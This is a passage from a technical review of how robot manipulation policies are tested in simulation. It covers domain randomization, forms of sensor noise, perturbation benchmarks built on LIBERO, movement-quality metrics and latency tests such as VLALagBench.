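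Jakobi concedes that features with no basis in reality can be subtle and hard to spot. In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux avoid having to list them. Their program runs a few controllers on the physical robot, measures how far each one's real behavior departs from its simulated behavior, and uses these measurements to predict the discrepancy for other controllers. It then looks for controllers with good scores in simulation and a small predicted discrepancy. With about ten experiments on the physical robot, this produced effective controllers for a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. However, the method can reject a good behavior just because the simulator models it badly.

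### Domain randomization in manipulation

In manipulation, the successor to Jakobi's method is domain randomization, which trains a policy on many randomly varied versions of a simulation so that the policy tolerates differences from reality. Unlike Jakobi, researchers usually start from a detailed physics engine, and they vary the quantities they expect to be wrong.

Biza, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics*, trained policies in PyBullet to stack blocks, using images from a depth camera above the table. They report that noise in real images often disrupted policies trained on perfect ones. So they retrained the policies with Perlin noise, a random pattern in which neighboring pixels have similar errors. It imitates the blobs of wrongly high or low values in real depth images. Unlike independent errors in each pixel, a blob doesn't average out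 over a small patch of the image. They also turned the blocks slightly at the start of each episode, because nobody can line up real blocks perfectly.

On a real arm, eight of the retrained policies succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, or 85 percent. Before the retraining, the policies for these eight tasks had succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of episodes in noise-free simulation. Some of the real failures still came from noise in the depth image, which made the robot miss a small roof-shaped block. Others happened because the real gripper was considerably larger than the simulated one or because it sometimes released blocks off-center, and neither change addressed these problems. Biza and colleagues give no success rate for the original policies on the real arm, so their results can't show how much the noise helped.

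More recent systems vary many more quantities. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, trained a robot hand to move an object it is holding to a given position and orientation. The table lists the range of every quantity they varied, next to the corresponding ranges from Pan and colleagues' peg task.

| What varies in training | Lin and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
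|---|---|---|
| Object mass | 10 to 100 g | 30 to 40 g |
| Object size | ±2.5% | None listed |
| Center of mass | Up to 5 mm off per axis | None listed |
| Rotational inertia | ×1 to ×4 | None listed |
| Friction | ×0.5 to ×2 | Coefficient of 0.2 to 0.4 for a peg at rest |
| Motor gains | ×0.5 to ×2 | ×0.8 to ×1.2 (position), ×0.7 to ×1.3 (velocity) |
| Wrist orientation | Any | ±0.02 radians of tilt |
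| Joint angle readings | ±0.02 radians | ±0.1 radians |
| Object pose readings | Standard deviation of 10 mm per axis and 5° | Not an input |
| Touch readings | Not an input | Force direction ±0.1 radians, strength ±10%, contact position ±1 mm, each with probability 0.2 |
| Delay | 0 to 150 ms for object pose | 50 ms for joint angles, 50 to 100 ms for touch |
| Missing readings | 3% of object poses, with the last one repeated | None listed |
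| Random pushes on the object | Standard deviation of 6.67 m/s² and 133 rad/s², with a probability of 1/3000 to 1/30 per step | None listed |

The joint noise differs by a factor of five between the two systems, and only one includes pushes, so there is evidently no standard set of ranges. For a 50-gram object, a push of one standard deviation is a force of about 0.33 newtons, or two thirds of the object's weight.

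The noise in Lin and colleagues' position readings is large for the task. The hand has to hold the object within 10 millimeters of the target for 20 consecutive control steps, but about 80 percent of readings are off by more than 10 millimeters if the errors along the three axes are independent and Gaussian. Lin and colleagues don't say whether they draw this noise once per episode or at every step. They probably draw it at every step, since a constant offset of this size would make the hand miss most targets. In that case, the noise doesn't prepare the policy for a constant camera offset.

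On the physical hand, the policy completed a sequence of three targets in 8 of 10 trials. A policy trained without a reward for keeping a secure grip completed only 2 of 10, but this comparison does not show what the randomization contributed. Lin and colleagues report that the policy still performs worse on the real hand than in simulation, which they attribute to imperfect contact modeling and errors in tracking the object.

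In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2020), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues tested how much randomization helped a robot hand turn a block. A policy trained without randomization mostly failed on the physical hand. Leaving out only the variation in physics reduced performance much more than leaving out only the observation noise, which suggests that noisy observations alone are a poor substitute for varied physics. These results are direct evidence for domain randomization, though for one hand and one kind of task.

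### Noise in training and noise in testing

The same code can add noise during training or testing, but for different purposes. Noise in training changes the policy that is learned, while noise in a test helps measure how often a finished policy succeeds under worse conditions.

Training noise can be larger than the real robot's errors, as long as the policy can still learn the task and doesn't come to depend on the noise. It is best to start testing with the error measured on the hardware, then increase it to find where the policy begins to fail.

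A test is easier for a policy when it includes only the noise the policy was trained on. Suppose a policy trained with camera offsets of up to 10 millimeters succeeds in 95 percent of new episodes with offsets in the same range. This confirms that the policy learned what the training was meant to teach, which is worth checking, but it is not evidence that the policy can cope with offsets of 15 millimeters or with a slow camera.

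The light seeker from 1995 is an extreme example because it depended on the noise it was trained with. It would have passed a test with double noise but probably failed one with the measured amount. Running it at several noise levels, including zero, would probably have revealed this dependence without a real robot.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Opto-Electronic Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Based on MZI for Robotic Manipulator Control*, trained two policies in PyBullet to move an arm to a target point. To help the policies transfer to a real arm, they added Gaussian noise to the visual position estimates, the joint angles and the motor output. In simulation, both policies came within 5 centimeters of the target in all 100 test trials. Yu and colleagues don't give the size of the noise or describe any test with larger errors. They also used no physical arm; the hardware in their experiments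 is an optical chip that computes part of the policy. The simulation results are therefore no evidence that the noise helps with transfer.

Pan and colleagues ran a more demanding test on their physical hand, using a kind of error that was absent from training. They hid a random 40 percent of the raw touch readings at each time step. Their training ranges include errors in contact force and position, but no missing readings. Their best policy's success rate at inserting pegs fell from 78 to 62 percent.

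## Simulation tests that move the objects or corrupt what the robot sees

Moving an object tests whether a policy can adapt to a new scene, while corrupting the object's reported position tests whether the policy can cope with wrong information. If a tester moves a cube 50 millimeters before the episode starts, the camera shows the new position, and a policy that locates the cube from the image can still pick it up. If the tester instead adds 50 millimeters to the cube's reported position, the fingers will miss the cube unless the policy detects the error from later observations.

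### Changing the scene at reset

To change an object's placement, the program draws an offset and a rotation before the policy's first observation. For the cube and the tray, a careful version looks like this:

1. Draw a distance and a direction for the cube's offset, and an angle for its rotation.
2. Move the cube and run collision detection. If the cube overlaps the tray or the arm, draw a new direction.
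3. Advance the physics with the arm still, and discard the scene if anything falls or slides.
4. Check that the arm can still reach everything and that the instruction still describes the scene.
5. Store the final offset with the result.

Step 2 redraws only the direction. Large offsets cause more overlaps than small ones, so redrawing the distance too would replace many large offsets with small ones and make the test easier than its stated range suggests.

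*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) runs a check like step 3 on scenes that a language model laid out. It runs 300 simulation steps under gravity and flags any object that moves more than about 2 centimeters. For step 4, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) preserves the relations that the instruction mentions, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" stays next to it. The best evidence that a scene is solvable is a scripted controller that is given every exact position and completes the task. If the script also fails, the policy's failure is only weak evidence of a flaw in the policy.

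### Five forms of observation error

Errors in the reported position can differ in form as well as size. The first three errors in the table all have a standard deviation of 10 millimeters. The policy receives 20 readings a second and averages the last ten.

| Form | How the program produces it | Error after averaging ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Fresh random draw for every reading | 3.2 mm |
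| Constant bias | One draw at reset, kept for the whole episode | 10 mm |
| Slow drift | 0.9 × previous error + small fresh draw | 8.5 mm |
| Delay | The true position from 0.1 seconds ago | None for a resting cube, 32.5 mm for one moving at 100 mm/s |
| Missing readings | The last value again, or zero | Depends on the replacement |

The first figure is 10/√10. Drift averages out poorly because neighboring readings share most of their error. With a delay, averaging increases the error, because the reading of the moving cube is already 10 millimeters behind and the average of ten readings lags by another 22.5 millimeters.

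The gripper from the earlier example has 15 millimeters to spare on each side of the cube. If the errors are Gaussian and the policy averages its readings, it will almost never miss because of independent noise, but it will miss about 8 percent of the time with drift and 13 percent with a constant bias. A test report that mentions only "10 millimeters of noise" could mean any of these. A policy that uses only its latest reading can't average out independent noise, so that noise is as harmful as a bias when the fingers close.

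Missing readings need a replacement value, and the choice of value can matter more than the number of missing readings. Repeating the last reading does little harm if the arm moves slowly, but a zero represents a specific position, which is usually wrong.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on LIBERO with three severity levels for each perturbation. For missing readings of the robot's own state, the mildest level repeats the previous value with a probability of 10 percent, the middle one substitutes zeros with a probability of 50 percent, and the strongest always substitutes zeros. TBD-VLA succeeded in 68, 39.5 and 0.5 percent of episodes at the three levels. The drop from the first level to the second could come from more missing readings, from the zeros, or from both. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 69.5, 72.5 and 70.5 percent, so it apparently makes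 little use of these readings or can do without them.

But π0.5 did depend on these readings when they were wrong. Its success rate was 68.5 percent when the gripper's reported pose was off by 10 millimeters and 5 degrees, 48 percent at 30 millimeters and 10 degrees, and 31 percent at 50 millimeters and 15 degrees. Plausible but false readings evidently did more damage than zeros. Chen and colleagues' table of settings lists the error sizes, and a separate data file records whether the program redraws the errors at every step.

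### The Colosseum and its comparison with a real arm

Systematic tests with many perturbations are fairly recent. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) took 20 tasks from RLBench, an earlier collection of manipulation tasks, and varied 14 factors. These included the color, texture and size of the objects, the table, the lighting, the camera's position, and unrelated objects (distractors). They chose tasks for which RLBench's scripts could still plan a solution after the changes. Object position was not one of the 14 factors because it already varied in every episode.

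They trained four policies on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task, and also tested a fifth that needed no training. They ran 25 episodes for each combination of task and factor. Compared with each policy's unperturbed success rate, individual factors lowered success by 30 to 50 percent, and all factors combined lowered it by at least 75 percent. Distractors and changes to the lighting or the target object's color lowered it the most.

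The combined test may also have made the tasks inherently harder. One policy, PerAct, fell from 34.5 to 6.4 percent, and it recovered only to about 27.5 percent when Pumacay and colleagues trained it on scenes with all the perturbations. So part of the loss remained even when the perturbations were no longer new to the policy.

They then rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects and a real Franka Panda arm. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm had an R² of 0.614, meaning that a straight-line fit predicting the real rates from the simulated ones accounts for 61 percent of the variance in the real rates. R² was 0.74 to 0.94 for seven factors, including lighting and distractors, but only 0.46 to 0.52 for object color, table texture and camera position.

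This is weaker evidence for simulation than it looks. The comparison used two PerAct models, one trained on simulated demonstrations and the other on five real demonstrations per task. It shows that similar policies have similar weaknesses in the two settings, but not that a simulated test predicts how the same policy will do on hardware. The R² for a single factor is also calculated across runs of four tasks. If pushing a block is easy and fitting a square peg is hard in both settings, the simulated and real success rates will agree even if the simulation gets the effect of the perturbation wrong. Comparing the drops in success rather than the success rates would avoid this problem.

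### Policies that score near the ceiling on LIBERO

By 2025, many VLAs succeeded in more than 95 percent of LIBERO episodes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only slightly, in where the objects start. A policy could therefore do well by repeating memorized movements.

To find out, they tested π0.5, its predecessor π0 and the open model OpenVLA, with 50 episodes per task. With the objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on LIBERO's "goal" suite, while π0.5 succeeded in 38 percent of episodes. In a test that gradually increased the offsets, success fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5. LIBERO's simulator works in meters, so 0.2 units is probably 20 centimeters. That is a long way on a tabletop, so at the larger offsets a tester would want a scripted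 run to confirm that the arm can reach the objects.

Reach doesn't explain some of their other observations. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still went to where the bottle had been and grasped at the air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm picked up the bottle as usual. These are individual examples, not counted trials, but they are hard to reconcile with a policy that finds the object named in the instruction.

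Fei and colleagues tested ten policies under seven kinds of perturbation in a larger study. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the policies and omits the results for reworded instructions.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Lighting | Background | Blur and fog | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
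| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

On unchanged scenes, the four policies are within 3 points of each other. With a moved camera, they are up to 55 points apart.

Geometry helps explain why moving the camera is so harmful. If the camera is 1 meter away, the smallest rotation in the test, 2 degrees, shifts everything in view by the equivalent of 35 millimeters, more than twice the gripper's clearance in the earlier example. For a policy that has learned a fixed link between places in the image and places on the table, a moved camera acts like a constant bias. A second camera on the wrist moves with the gripper and shows the error as the fingers approach, which fits the large difference between the first two rows. When Fei and colleagues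 blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of episodes.

The last column combines distractors with moved targets. Fei and colleagues found that for several policies, including π0 and UniVLA, distractors made little difference and moved targets caused most of the drop in performance, which is consistent with the LIBERO-PRO results.

They also applied perturbations in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair. If the effects were independent, a perturbation that leaves 80 percent of the original successes and another that leaves 70 percent would together leave 56 percent. The measured success rates were consistently lower than such predictions, so testing one perturbation at a time can overestimate performance in a messy workplace.

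The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark leaves out scenes that all or most of the tested policies solved. This reduced 14,000 candidate scenes to 10,030 and made the benchmark harder than a random sample of its own perturbations. OpenVLA-OFT's scores fell modestly as a result, from 59.7 to 56.4 percent with a moved camera and from 37.2 to 31.9 percent with a new starting pose. Still, a policy's score does not estimate how often it would succeed under random perturbations of this size.

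Training on perturbed scenes closes much of the gap. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes, which raised its success rate with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. The policy became robust mainly to the kinds of changes it had trained on. The training scenes did not vary the arm's starting pose, and the success rate with a changed pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

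Newer policies do far better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 87.8 percent of LIBERO-Plus episodes overall and 96.2 percent of those with a new starting pose. π0.5 scores 2.1 points lower overall. The collapses seen in 2025 no longer describe the best policies available, although the new policy still has difficulty with moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene.

### Corrupted images

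Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested π0 on LIBERO with six kinds of image corruption, and found it even more fragile when they added errors to its actions. They also trained two new versions of the policy. They trained one with randomly chosen corruptions of its inputs. They trained the other, also called RobustVLA, mostly with whichever corruption was currently increasing its training error the most, and taught it to output the same actions as for the clean input. Its training also included worst-case errors in the actions. The table gives success rates in percent.

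| Corruption | Size | π0 | Random corruptions in training | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 70 on a scale of 0 to 255 | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 10% of pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Motion blur | Standard deviation of 1 pixel | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
| Color changes | Factor of up to 0.4 | 61.7 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Rotation | Up to 20° | 73.3 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
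| Shift | Up to 15% of the image | 74.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |

RobustVLA's results are impressive, but it was trained on these kinds of corruption, so the results show little about how it would handle an unfamiliar camera fault. Some of the corruptions are also unrealistic. For example, a camera with a tenth of its pixels dead is broken, and an ordinary median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, would remove almost all of the damage before the image reached the policy.

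Guo and colleagues also tested RobustVLA on a physical arm, where it did much better than π0 after training on only 25 demonstrations. For the camera, they applied the same artificial corruptions to the real images, so the test confirms that the training works on real images with artificial noise, but not that the noise resembles real camera errors.

The same name can refer to very different tests. Guo and colleagues' "motion blur" spreads each pixel equally in all directions, like an out-of-focus lens, and it barely affected π0. Chen and colleagues smear the image along one direction, as a moving camera does. With smears of 5, 9 and 15 pixels, π0.5 succeeded in 65, 34.5 and 0.5 percent of episodes, whereas TBD-VLA stayed at around 65 percent. The Gaussian noise tests differ in strength. Chen and colleagues' strongest setting has a standard deviation of about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255, less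 than a fifth of Guo and colleagues' value, and it lowered π0.5's success rate by only 4 percentage points compared with the weakest setting.

Some of Chen and colleagues' results are puzzling, though, because stronger perturbations sometimes did less harm than weaker ones. π0.5 succeeded in 97 percent of episodes on unperturbed scenes, but in 74.5 percent with JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible. Another policy, GR00T-N1.7, fell from 95 to 61.5 percent with the same compression, but rose slightly to 65 percent when the quality dropped to 20. Stranger still, π0.5 succeeded in 75.5 percent of episodes with one distractor on the table and in 93 percent with five.

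This pattern suggests that something other than the perturbations differed between the perturbed and unperturbed runs. The paper does not explain it. One possible cause is the limit of 220 steps per episode, since a quarter of the tasks come from LIBERO's "long" suite and failing most of them would lower the success rate by about this much. But the same limit should have applied to the unperturbed runs. Until someone finds the cause, comparisons between severity levels of one perturbation are more trustworthy than comparisons with the unperturbed rate. Running each perturbation's code with the perturbation set to zero would have exposed the problem, because the results should match the unperturbed runs exactly if the simulator and policy are deterministic.

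### Successful episodes with worse movements

A success checker gives the same score to an arm that places the bowl smoothly and one that drops it, picks it up again and then places it. In *Is Success All You Need?* (October 2026), Higham, Izzo and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They ran π0.5 and a policy called VLANeXt on all of LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, and OpenVLA-OFT on one of the four suites. They then compared only the successful episodes, with and without perturbations.

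They recorded how long each episode took, how far the fingers opened and closed in total, and how jerky the motion was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. From four successive gripper positions x₁ to x₄, one control step Δt apart, it is approximately

jerk = (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) / Δt³

High jerk stresses a real arm and can wear it out sooner. For each task, Higham and colleagues calculated the percentage change in the average, then took the median over the ten tasks in a suite. The table shows two perturbations from the suite that tests spatial relations.

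| Policy and perturbation | Success rate | Duration | Jerk | Finger movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, camera moved | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt, camera moved | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |
| π0.5, new background | 97.1% | +10.3% | −1.6% | +26.4% |
| VLANeXt, new background | 95.2% | +6.3% | −0.4% | +3.0% |

With the camera moved, the two policies look equally robust by success rate, but π0.5 moves much less cleanly. The new background is perhaps more revealing, because π0.5's success rate barely changed from its original 98.8 percent while its fingers moved more. The extra movement suggests that it needed more attempts to grasp the bowl, although Higham and colleagues did not count attempts.

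Across all 63 combinations of policy, suite and perturbation, larger losses in success tended to go with larger changes in movement. The rank correlation was 0.56 for finger movement, 0.52 for duration and 0.43 for average jerk, so the success rate gives some indication of how the movement has changed, but not a reliable one. Movements also became less consistent. In the spatial suite, moving the camera increased the typical spread in π0.5's episode durations by 142 percent.

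There are two reasons for caution about the exact percentages. LIBERO-Plus leaves out the easiest perturbed scenes, so some of the change may come from comparing ordinary scenes with harder ones. Discarding failed episodes can also hide the harm a perturbation does. If a policy normally recovers from a bad grasp but can't do so with a perturbed image, the episodes with bad grasps become failures and are discarded, leaving only the clean ones. Higham and colleagues suggest this may be why some perturbations made the successful movements more uniform. For example, with changed lighting in the goal suite, the spread in π0.5's finger movement fell by 28 percent.

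Recording specific events is more informative than measuring movement in general. Yang and colleagues' benchmark automatically logs dropped objects, gripper collisions and attempts to grasp the wrong object. In one example, the checker reports success even though the robot dropped a milk jug outside the bin on the way and also put in an orange that it should have left alone.

### Who decides how large the perturbations are?

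The success rate on a benchmark depends heavily on the ranges its designers choose. Suppose a policy always succeeds when the cube is less than 20 millimeters from its usual place and always fails beyond that. If the test draws distances evenly between 0 and 25 millimeters, the success rate is 80 percent. For the same policy, it falls to 40 percent with a maximum of 50 millimeters and 20 percent with a maximum of 100 millimeters.

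Success rates can differ widely between tests that move objects. π0 succeeds in 70.4 percent of LIBERO-Plus episodes with moved or added objects, but it never succeeds with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO's goal suite. LIBERO-Plus describes its perturbations as "modest," but some of them double the camera's original distance. A reader who sees only that success fell "from 95% to below 30%" could easily assume the camera had moved only slightly.

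One answer is to report a curve of success against size, as in the earlier test loop, which would show the same cutoff at 20 millimeters in all three tests. Yang and colleagues extend this idea to several quantities at once. They vary things like camera displacement and object distance continuously, then train a neural network to estimate which values are most common among the successful episodes. By Bayes' rule,

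p(values | success) ∝ p(success | values) × p(values)

The last factor is the range, which the tester chooses. Dividing by it leaves a curve proportional to the success rate at each value. If there are enough episodes and the network fits them well, the range determines how much of the curve the tester sees but not its shape.

A factory can't tell from the curve alone which part of it matters. For sensor errors, the tester can find out by measuring the hardware, for example by taking 100 readings of the cube at each of 20 marked positions. The scatter at one position gives the independent noise, and the average error gives the bias. Repeating the measurement a few hours later shows the drift, and gaps in the log show how often readings go missing. If the bias is 4 millimeters and the scatter is 2, the tester can start from these values and then double and quadruple them.

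The camera's bias stays the same until someone recalibrates it, so estimating how the bias varies takes many calibrations rather than many readings. Even if five calibrations all come within 4 millimeters, the error could be much larger after someone knocks the camera and nobody notices. That is a good reason to test well beyond the measured range, as long as the report keeps those results separate from the ones for normal operation.

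The right range of object positions to test depends on where people or machines will leave the cube, not on sensor error. A tester can find this range by photographing the workplace over a few weeks. If a policy's performance collapses when the cube is moved 20 centimeters, that doesn't matter for a job where a fixture always holds the cube to within 5 millimeters, but it would rule the policy out for a kitchen, where a bowl may be anywhere on the counter.

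## Simulation tests that delay the robot's actions

A physical robot has latency, which is the time between an observation and the start of the action computed from it. Latency includes the policy's computation and any communication with a remote computer. If the object is moving, a policy can identify its position perfectly and still close the fingers in the wrong place.

### Simulators that wait for the policy

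Most simulators pause while the policy computes, as PyBullet does by default, so latency can't affect the result. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent operate simulated robots by writing and running programs, and it succeeded in 87 percent of LIBERO-PRO episodes. They acknowledge that simulated time stops while the agent deliberates, so this figure doesn't include the effects of latency, such as an object moving before the agent finishes a program.

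Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* that RoboTwin, a collection of tasks for two-armed robots, has the same flaw. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAVEL* that LIBERO has it too. Time limits don't help if they count simulated time. The benchmark *Mind2Act World* (2026) includes timed tasks, but its simulation pauses while the policy computes, so a slow policy has as long to respond as a fast one.

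The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites two comparisons between paused and running worlds. In the Embodied First Exam test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 dynamic tasks with the world paused and 17 with it running. In RT-Safe, the completion rate hardly changed (91.3 percent paused, 94.1 percent running), but collisions were 12.3 times as frequent with the world running. The share of runs that finished without a safety event fell from 19.8 to 0.7 percent. A latency test that records only task completion would miss this decline in safety.

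### Converting a delay into control steps

To inject a delay, the tester converts it into control steps. At 20 commands a second, each step lasts 50 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond delay is two steps. The simulator still pauses while it queries the policy, but the program withholds the new actions for two steps while the objects keep moving. The delay therefore doesn't depend on the speed of the tester's computer, and the episode stays repeatable.

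Few real latencies are a whole number of control steps, and papers round them differently. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rounds up, so with 50-millisecond steps, a latency of 72.8 milliseconds counts as 100. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the delay by rounding down, which would make it 50. But the paper doesn't seem to follow this definition for its physical arm, which receives 15 commands a second and has a latency of 122 to 140 milliseconds. Rounding down gives one or two steps, but the paper reports two or three. A test report should therefore give the delay in milliseconds along with the control rate.

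Another approach is to let the simulator run while the policy computes. The result then depends on the simulator's speed, which Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Reflex*, describe with the real-time factor:

real-time factor = simulated time / wall-clock time

If the simulator runs at half real speed, a 200-millisecond computation takes only 100 milliseconds of simulated time, so the policy appears faster than it is.

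The result also depends on the software that runs the policy. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, Chen, Yu and colleagues measured a median of 273 milliseconds before π0.5's first action was ready. Even at the 99th percentile, Wen and colleagues measured 61 milliseconds with one program and 33 with another on the same type of card. The measurements differ in what they include, but a delay test at a single latency can't represent every installation of a policy.

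### Waiting or moving during the computation

Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in one computation. The robot executes some or all of these actions before it switches to a new chunk. While the policy computes the new chunk, the robot can either hold still (synchronous execution) or continue with the old one (asynchronous execution).

Whether the robot waits during a delay can matter more than how long the delay is. *Homeward* (2026) presents a method for restoring the camera view that a policy was trained with, and describes two tests with a delay of 0.25 seconds. In the first, the robot held still during the delay, and success with the method changed by −3.7 to +1.2 percentage points. In the second, the robot never waited and the policy received observations 0.25 seconds old. Policies without the method lost 15 to 48 points, and those with it lost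 38 to 70.

The second test is harsh because the robot repeats movements it has already made. Suppose the gripper is 10 centimeters from a cube when the camera takes the image, and moves 3 centimeters closer during the computation. If the robot executes the whole new chunk, it goes 3 centimeters too far. Wen and colleagues avoid this by skipping the actions at the start of the chunk that were due during the computation.

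They also calculate how old the observations are when the robot acts on them. Let H be the number of actions that the robot executes from each chunk and L the latency in steps. If the robot waits, the first action starts L steps after the observation and the last one H − 1 steps later, so the average age is

(H − 1)/2 + L

An asynchronous robot can start each computation as late as possible, so that the new chunk is ready just when it is needed. Wen and colleagues call this lazy execution. It gives the same average age but no pauses. In continuous execution, the policy starts a new computation as soon as the last one finishes, so the robot executes only L actions from each chunk, with ages from L to 2L − 1 steps. The table shows the average ages for H = 5 at 20 commands a second.

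| Execution | Average age in steps | Latency of 50 ms | Latency of 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | (H − 1)/2 + L | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Lazy | (H − 1)/2 + L | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Continuous | (3L − 1)/2 | 50 ms | 275 ms |

Even with no latency, a robot that executes five actions per chunk acts on observations that are 100 milliseconds old on average. Continuous execution with a latency of 50 milliseconds halves this age but requires far more computation.

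### Four tasks with moving targets

VLALagBench, published in November 2026, is the most systematic test of latency in manipulation so far. Wen and colleagues built it on LIBERO because the policies they chose almost always succeed there when the scene is static. On RoboCasa365, π0.5 succeeds in only 16.9 percent of static episodes, so failures with other causes would obscure the effect of latency.

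The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Release:** drop a package of cream cheese into a moving basket.
- **Set-down:** place a bowl on a moving plate.
- **Grasping:** pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet and put it on a stationary plate.
- **Articulated manipulation:** open a drawer of a moving cabinet.

The target moves along a closed, roughly elliptical path at a constant speed between 0.001 and 0.2 meters per second. The policies are π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, and the latencies range from 0 to 250 milliseconds. Each success rate comes from 200 episodes, one for each combination of 50 initial layouts, two starting points on the path and two directions of travel.

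An episode ends after 600 executed actions, not counting the steps the robot spends waiting, so a slow policy doesn't fail simply because it ran out of time. Pauses would do more harm in a factory with a fixed deadline.

When the robot waited for π0.5 and the target moved at 0.1 meters per second, 100 milliseconds of latency reduced set-down success from 71.5 to 40.5 percent, but grasping success only from 86.5 to 74.0 percent. The difference between these two drops is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. With nearly static targets, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed success by only a few percentage points in any task.

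The robot failed mainly when it had to meet the moving target. In the grasping task, a latency of 200 milliseconds lowered the share of episodes in which π0.5 picked up the moving bowl from 85 to 73 percent, averaged over all speeds. Once π0.5 held the bowl, its success rate at placing it on the stationary plate changed little, from 94 to 91 percent.

### Old observations and pauses

Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to two causes. One is that the policy acts on old observations, which matters most for precise tasks. The bowl's center has to end up within 3 centimeters of the plate's center, and a plate moving at 0.1 meters per second travels 2 centimeters in 200 milliseconds, two thirds of that tolerance. The same shift rarely matters for the basket, because its opening is 12.2 centimeters wide.

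The other cause is that the robot stops while it waits. The policies learned from demonstrations with static objects, and π0.5 moves the hand at nearly the same speed however fast the target moves. In the release task, pauses of 200 milliseconds cut the hand's average approach speed by 34 percent, and it fell behind the basket.

To separate the two causes, Wen and colleagues treat latency as if it made the target faster. Their model predicts that success at speed v with latency equals success at speed λv without it, where

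λ = 1 + a × (average age − average age without latency) / (average age without latency) + b × (waiting steps / executed steps)

The constant a measures how sensitive a policy is to old observations in a particular task, and b measures how sensitive it is to pauses. For π0.5 on set-down, the fitted values are a = 0.33 and b = 0.32. With a latency of 200 milliseconds, L is 4 and the average age rises from 2 steps to 6. A robot that waits pauses for 4 steps after every 5 actions, so

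λ = 1 + 0.33 × (6 − 2)/2 + 0.32 × 4/5 = 1.92

With latency, a plate moving at 0.1 meters per second is therefore about as hard a target as one moving at 0.19 meters per second without it. The same calculation for all four tasks shows how much π0.5 gains when the robot uses lazy execution to keep moving.

| Task | a (old observations) | b (pauses) | λ if the robot waits | λ if it keeps moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
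| Release | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Set-down | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Grasping | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Articulated | −0.03 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.94 |

Keeping the robot moving removes nearly all of the added difficulty for the basket and the drawer but little of it for grasping. This fits the success rates measured for the basket at 0.1 meters per second and 200 milliseconds, where π0.5 succeeded in 48.5 percent of release episodes when it waited and 81.5 percent when it kept moving.

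The model also explains how a policy can succeed more often with latency than without it. In continuous execution with a latency of 50 milliseconds, λ for set-down is 0.84, so a plate moving at 0.125 meters per second should be about as easy as one moving at 0.104 without latency. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0 percent of these episodes. Without latency, it succeeded in 51.5 percent at the same speed and 71.5 percent at 0.1 meters per second.

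Wen and colleagues fitted the constants at latencies of 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds, then used them to predict success at 50, 150 and 250. The typical error for π0.5 was 5.7 points, and sampling noise alone would produce about 4.0. The fit is good, but two of the three predicted latencies lie between the fitted ones, and the constants have to be fitted again for each policy and task.

### Starting positions and static scenes

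An object that travels along a path also starts in places the policy has not seen before. All three policies succeed in about 97 percent of static episodes with LIBERO's original layouts. With the starting point on the path, a target speed of only 1 millimeter per second and no latency, the rates in percent were quite different:

| Policy | Grasping | Articulated | Set-down | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
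| π0.5 | 98.5 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 |
| MolmoAct2 | 99.5 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.0 | 69.5 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

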